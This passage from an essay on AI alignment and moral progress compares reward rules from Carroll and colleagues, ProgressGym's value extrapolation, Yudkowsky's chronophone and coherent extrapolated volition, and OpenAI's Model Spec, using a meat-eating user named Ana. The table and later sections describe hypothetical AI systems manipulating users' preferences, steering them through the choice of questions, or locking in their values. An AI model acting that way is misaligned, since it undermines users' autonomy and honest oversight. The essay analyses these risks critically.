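| Rule | Whose judgment counts | What could go wrong for Ana |
|---|---|---|
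| Real-time reward | Ana's at each moment | The AI steers her toward whichever view makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | Any method of persuasion is acceptable if she is glad afterwards |
| Initial reward | Ana's at the start | The AI keeps promoting meat after she has changed her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The Ana who would have existed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on the views she would have reached anyway |
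| Constrained real-time reward | Ana's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her values develop | The AI can hardly discuss meat with her |
| Myopic reward | Ana's, one step ahead | The AI plans badly and may still influence her when this pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose wrongly |
| ParetoUD | Every Ana who could exist, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | If they disagree enough, the AI does nothing |

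Carroll and colleagues' main result is that all eight rules either risk influence that people would not want or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Their examples are tiny invented worlds, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They assume that the designers know people's preferences and exactly how these will change, so a perfect forecast would not remove the difficulty.

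The mathematics also can't be used to identify which influence is bad. If Bob hated his first piano lesson and came to love the later ones, the numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but most people would be glad that somebody had pushed him.

ProgressGym's extrapolative algorithms come closest to the natural shifts rule, but they apply future values to present actions. An extrapolative algorithm applies the values of a later century to tonight's dinner, whereas the natural shifts rule would apply the values of 2050 to a dinner in 2050.

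ParetoUD suggests a modest way to use the forecast about meat. If the AI finds a bean stew that Ana likes better than her usual beef stew and that costs less, she benefits whether or not she ever rejects meat. Developers can look for such suggestions without deciding whether Ana's present or predicted values are right. This would spare some animals, though far fewer than refusing to order meat would.

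### Why a trend can't supply a new idea

Accurate forecasts may also miss the changes that matter most. Qiu and colleagues write that new moral concepts seem to have been a primary force in moral progress, and that they don't know how a method that learns from past data could produce them.

The history of opinion about animals shows the problem. In 1900, many people already thought it wrong to beat a horse. Extrapolating from that view might yield gentler handling, larger cages and less painful slaughter. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism", which presents favouring one's own species as a prejudice comparable to racism. Someone who accepts this comparison may object even to painless slaughter, an objection that more concern about cruelty does not by itself lead to.

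ProgressGym's extrapolation formula can't overcome this limit because it only reweights answers to a fixed list of questions, but the language model ProgressGym trains might. Ryder's idea combined two older ones, concern for animals and opposition to racism, and language models often combine ideas. A model trained on texts up to 1969 might produce something similar if asked the right question. But it would also produce thousands of worthless combinations, and extrapolating a trend can't show which one is good.

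### A telephone to Archimedes

In *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a telephone that lets people today advise Archimedes, who lived in Syracuse in the third century BC. The telephone transmits the way of thinking behind the words instead of the words. If a caller recommends votes for women because everyone around them approves of it, Archimedes hears a recommendation for rule by a virtuous tyrant, because that is what everyone around him approves of.

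Clever arguments don't help. A caller who starts from the conclusion that all people should be equal before the law, and then builds a neutral-sounding case for it, is defending the opinion of their own time, so Archimedes hears an equally elegant case for the privileges of rich male landowners. Recommending the scientific method also fails. It is our culture's accepted way of finding things out, so Archimedes hears Plato's low opinion of observation instead.

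Real doubt does get through. If the caller has seriously wondered whether science as people practise it might be flawed, Archimedes hears a serious doubt about deferring to authority, but he hears only pretended doubt if the caller is pretending. Yudkowsky reasons that the first people to turn against slavery can't have been looking for arguments against it, since anyone looking for those had already turned against it.

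The same test applies to alignment methods. An AI in 1700 that gave people what they preferred would have helped slave traders, and one that continued the trend of its time might have helped them more. To avoid repeating the moral errors of its period, an AI needs some way to discover that the prevailing view is wrong without knowing in advance what should replace it. It might look for contradictions between a society's principles and its practices, or for complaints from people whom the society ignores.

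Experiments on historical texts can easily fail this test without anyone noticing. Researchers who adjust an algorithm until it rejects slavery when run on texts from 1800 already know what conclusion it should reach, so they may have built that conclusion into a method that looks neutral.

One reader proposed telling Archimedes about plant rights. This was a good answer, because under Yudkowsky's rule an idea comes out as one that wasn't obvious in Archimedes' time only if it isn't obvious today. It also shows how hard it would be to judge a method that worked, since some of its conclusions would probably sound as odd to us as plant rights do, and so would many of its mistakes. Another reader objected that there is no unique way to match modern ideas with ancient ones. That is a fair complaint about the telephone, but it doesn't refute the main point that a period's standard opinions can't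 by themselves lead beyond it.

### Moral philosophy and Socratic questions

Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems that reason about ethics might supply the new concepts that extrapolation can't. In the Manifund application, Qiu writes that an AI could do this by working on moral philosophy itself or by asking people questions that prompt them to think, as Socrates did.

An AI philosopher would look for principles that explain our firmest judgments, test them on difficult cases, and propose changes where they conflict. There is little evidence that current systems can do this well. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one in which Eric Schwitzgebel and others built a language model of a philosopher, but imitating a philosopher is easier than having a new moral idea. The order effects that Wasson and colleagues found in 2026 and the yes-or-no biases that Huang found also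 call for caution. Even if better models overcame these problems, it would be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar conclusion was an insight or an error, because we can't check a moral argument the way we check a mathematical proof.

With the Socratic approach, people draw their own conclusions. The AI might ask Ana why she would never hurt a dog. If she answered that dogs feel pain, it could ask whether that also applies to pigs. She might decide to give up pork, or she might decide that her real reason is that dogs are companions and she has no such bond with pigs. The AI could then ask whether she would hurt a stray dog. This kind of conversation gives her a chance to find a mistake in her own views, which a forecast of other people's views doesn't.

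Questioning people can also manipulate them, since the choice of questions affects their answers. On Yudkowsky's telephone, questions from someone with a fixed conclusion in mind come out as a Socratic defence of authority. People may not notice the steering, as the participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment apparently didn't. A developer could check for it by having the AI question convinced vegetarians as hard as it questions meat-eaters, and by randomly varying the order of the arguments. If people's conclusions depended mainly on the order, the AI would be steering them more than helping them think.

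### What people would want if they knew more

These proposals descend from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). An AI following it would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

Applied to eating meat, coherent extrapolated volition is what today's meat-eaters would want if they understood farming and animal minds and had plenty of time to think. This differs from a forecast of what people will value in fifty years, because those people may be badly informed, or may have given up meat only because it became expensive. Extrapolation could therefore lead to a conclusion that no future majority will hold.

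The difficulty is specifying the improvement. The designers would have to decide whether a visit to a slaughterhouse gives Ana information or overwhelms her judgment with disgust, and whether the improved Ana should care about tradition as much as she does now. Different answers could produce different improved Anas, and nobody could ask the improved Ana whether the designers had chosen well. If the improved versions of different people still disagreed about meat, the proposal would give the AI no instruction on the subject.

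Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, which requires a moral choice about whose values are correct. They add that an AI aiming at the right values can change people so that they no longer hold those values. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that judges everything by this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him to pursue an ambition he no longer has.

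Coherent extrapolated volition is still useful as a question for people to ask about their own opinions. It is much riskier as a goal for an AI to pursue on its own, because the AI's actions would depend heavily on a calculation that no living person can check.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has largely chosen to follow its users within fixed limits and to keep the rules open to revision. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. It also rules out using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The document ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's most basic rules first, then those from its system messages, outside developers and users, in that order.

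OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue this goal on their own. It argues that if OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. It also argues that greater intelligence won't settle such questions, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another.

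One of its examples, which resembles the case of meat, is a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. By the same reasoning, it should help someone open a butcher's shop, regardless of what people will think of butchers in fifty years.

OpenAI's models follow users except where the company has set limits. It prohibits any use of its models for torture, human trafficking or forced labour, so a majority in favour of slavery could not change the rule just by asking the model. This protects a moral advance that has already happened, but a company with the same structure in 1750 would probably have set different limits.

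OpenAI expects to keep changing the rules, and lists public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in its safety policies, and new products as the usual reasons. A shift in public opinion about meat could lead to an update through feedback, but forecasts of moral opinion are not on the list. The document usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of what the models currently do, whereas ProgressGym's algorithms look ahead by a century or two.

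Written rules make moral change easier to see and dispute. If a model recommended less meat each year, few users would notice, but they could object to a published rule requiring this. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the company's written rules for its models, and the public can comment, but OpenAI staff approve the final version.

Revision also depends on somebody wanting it. Carroll and colleagues share Qiu's worry that regular retraining may not undo lock-in. If the AI had spent years reassuring Ana about meat, she would not complain about it in her feedback. Developers who rely on revision would therefore need to hear from people who seldom use their AI, and to give regular users a real chance to question what it has told them.
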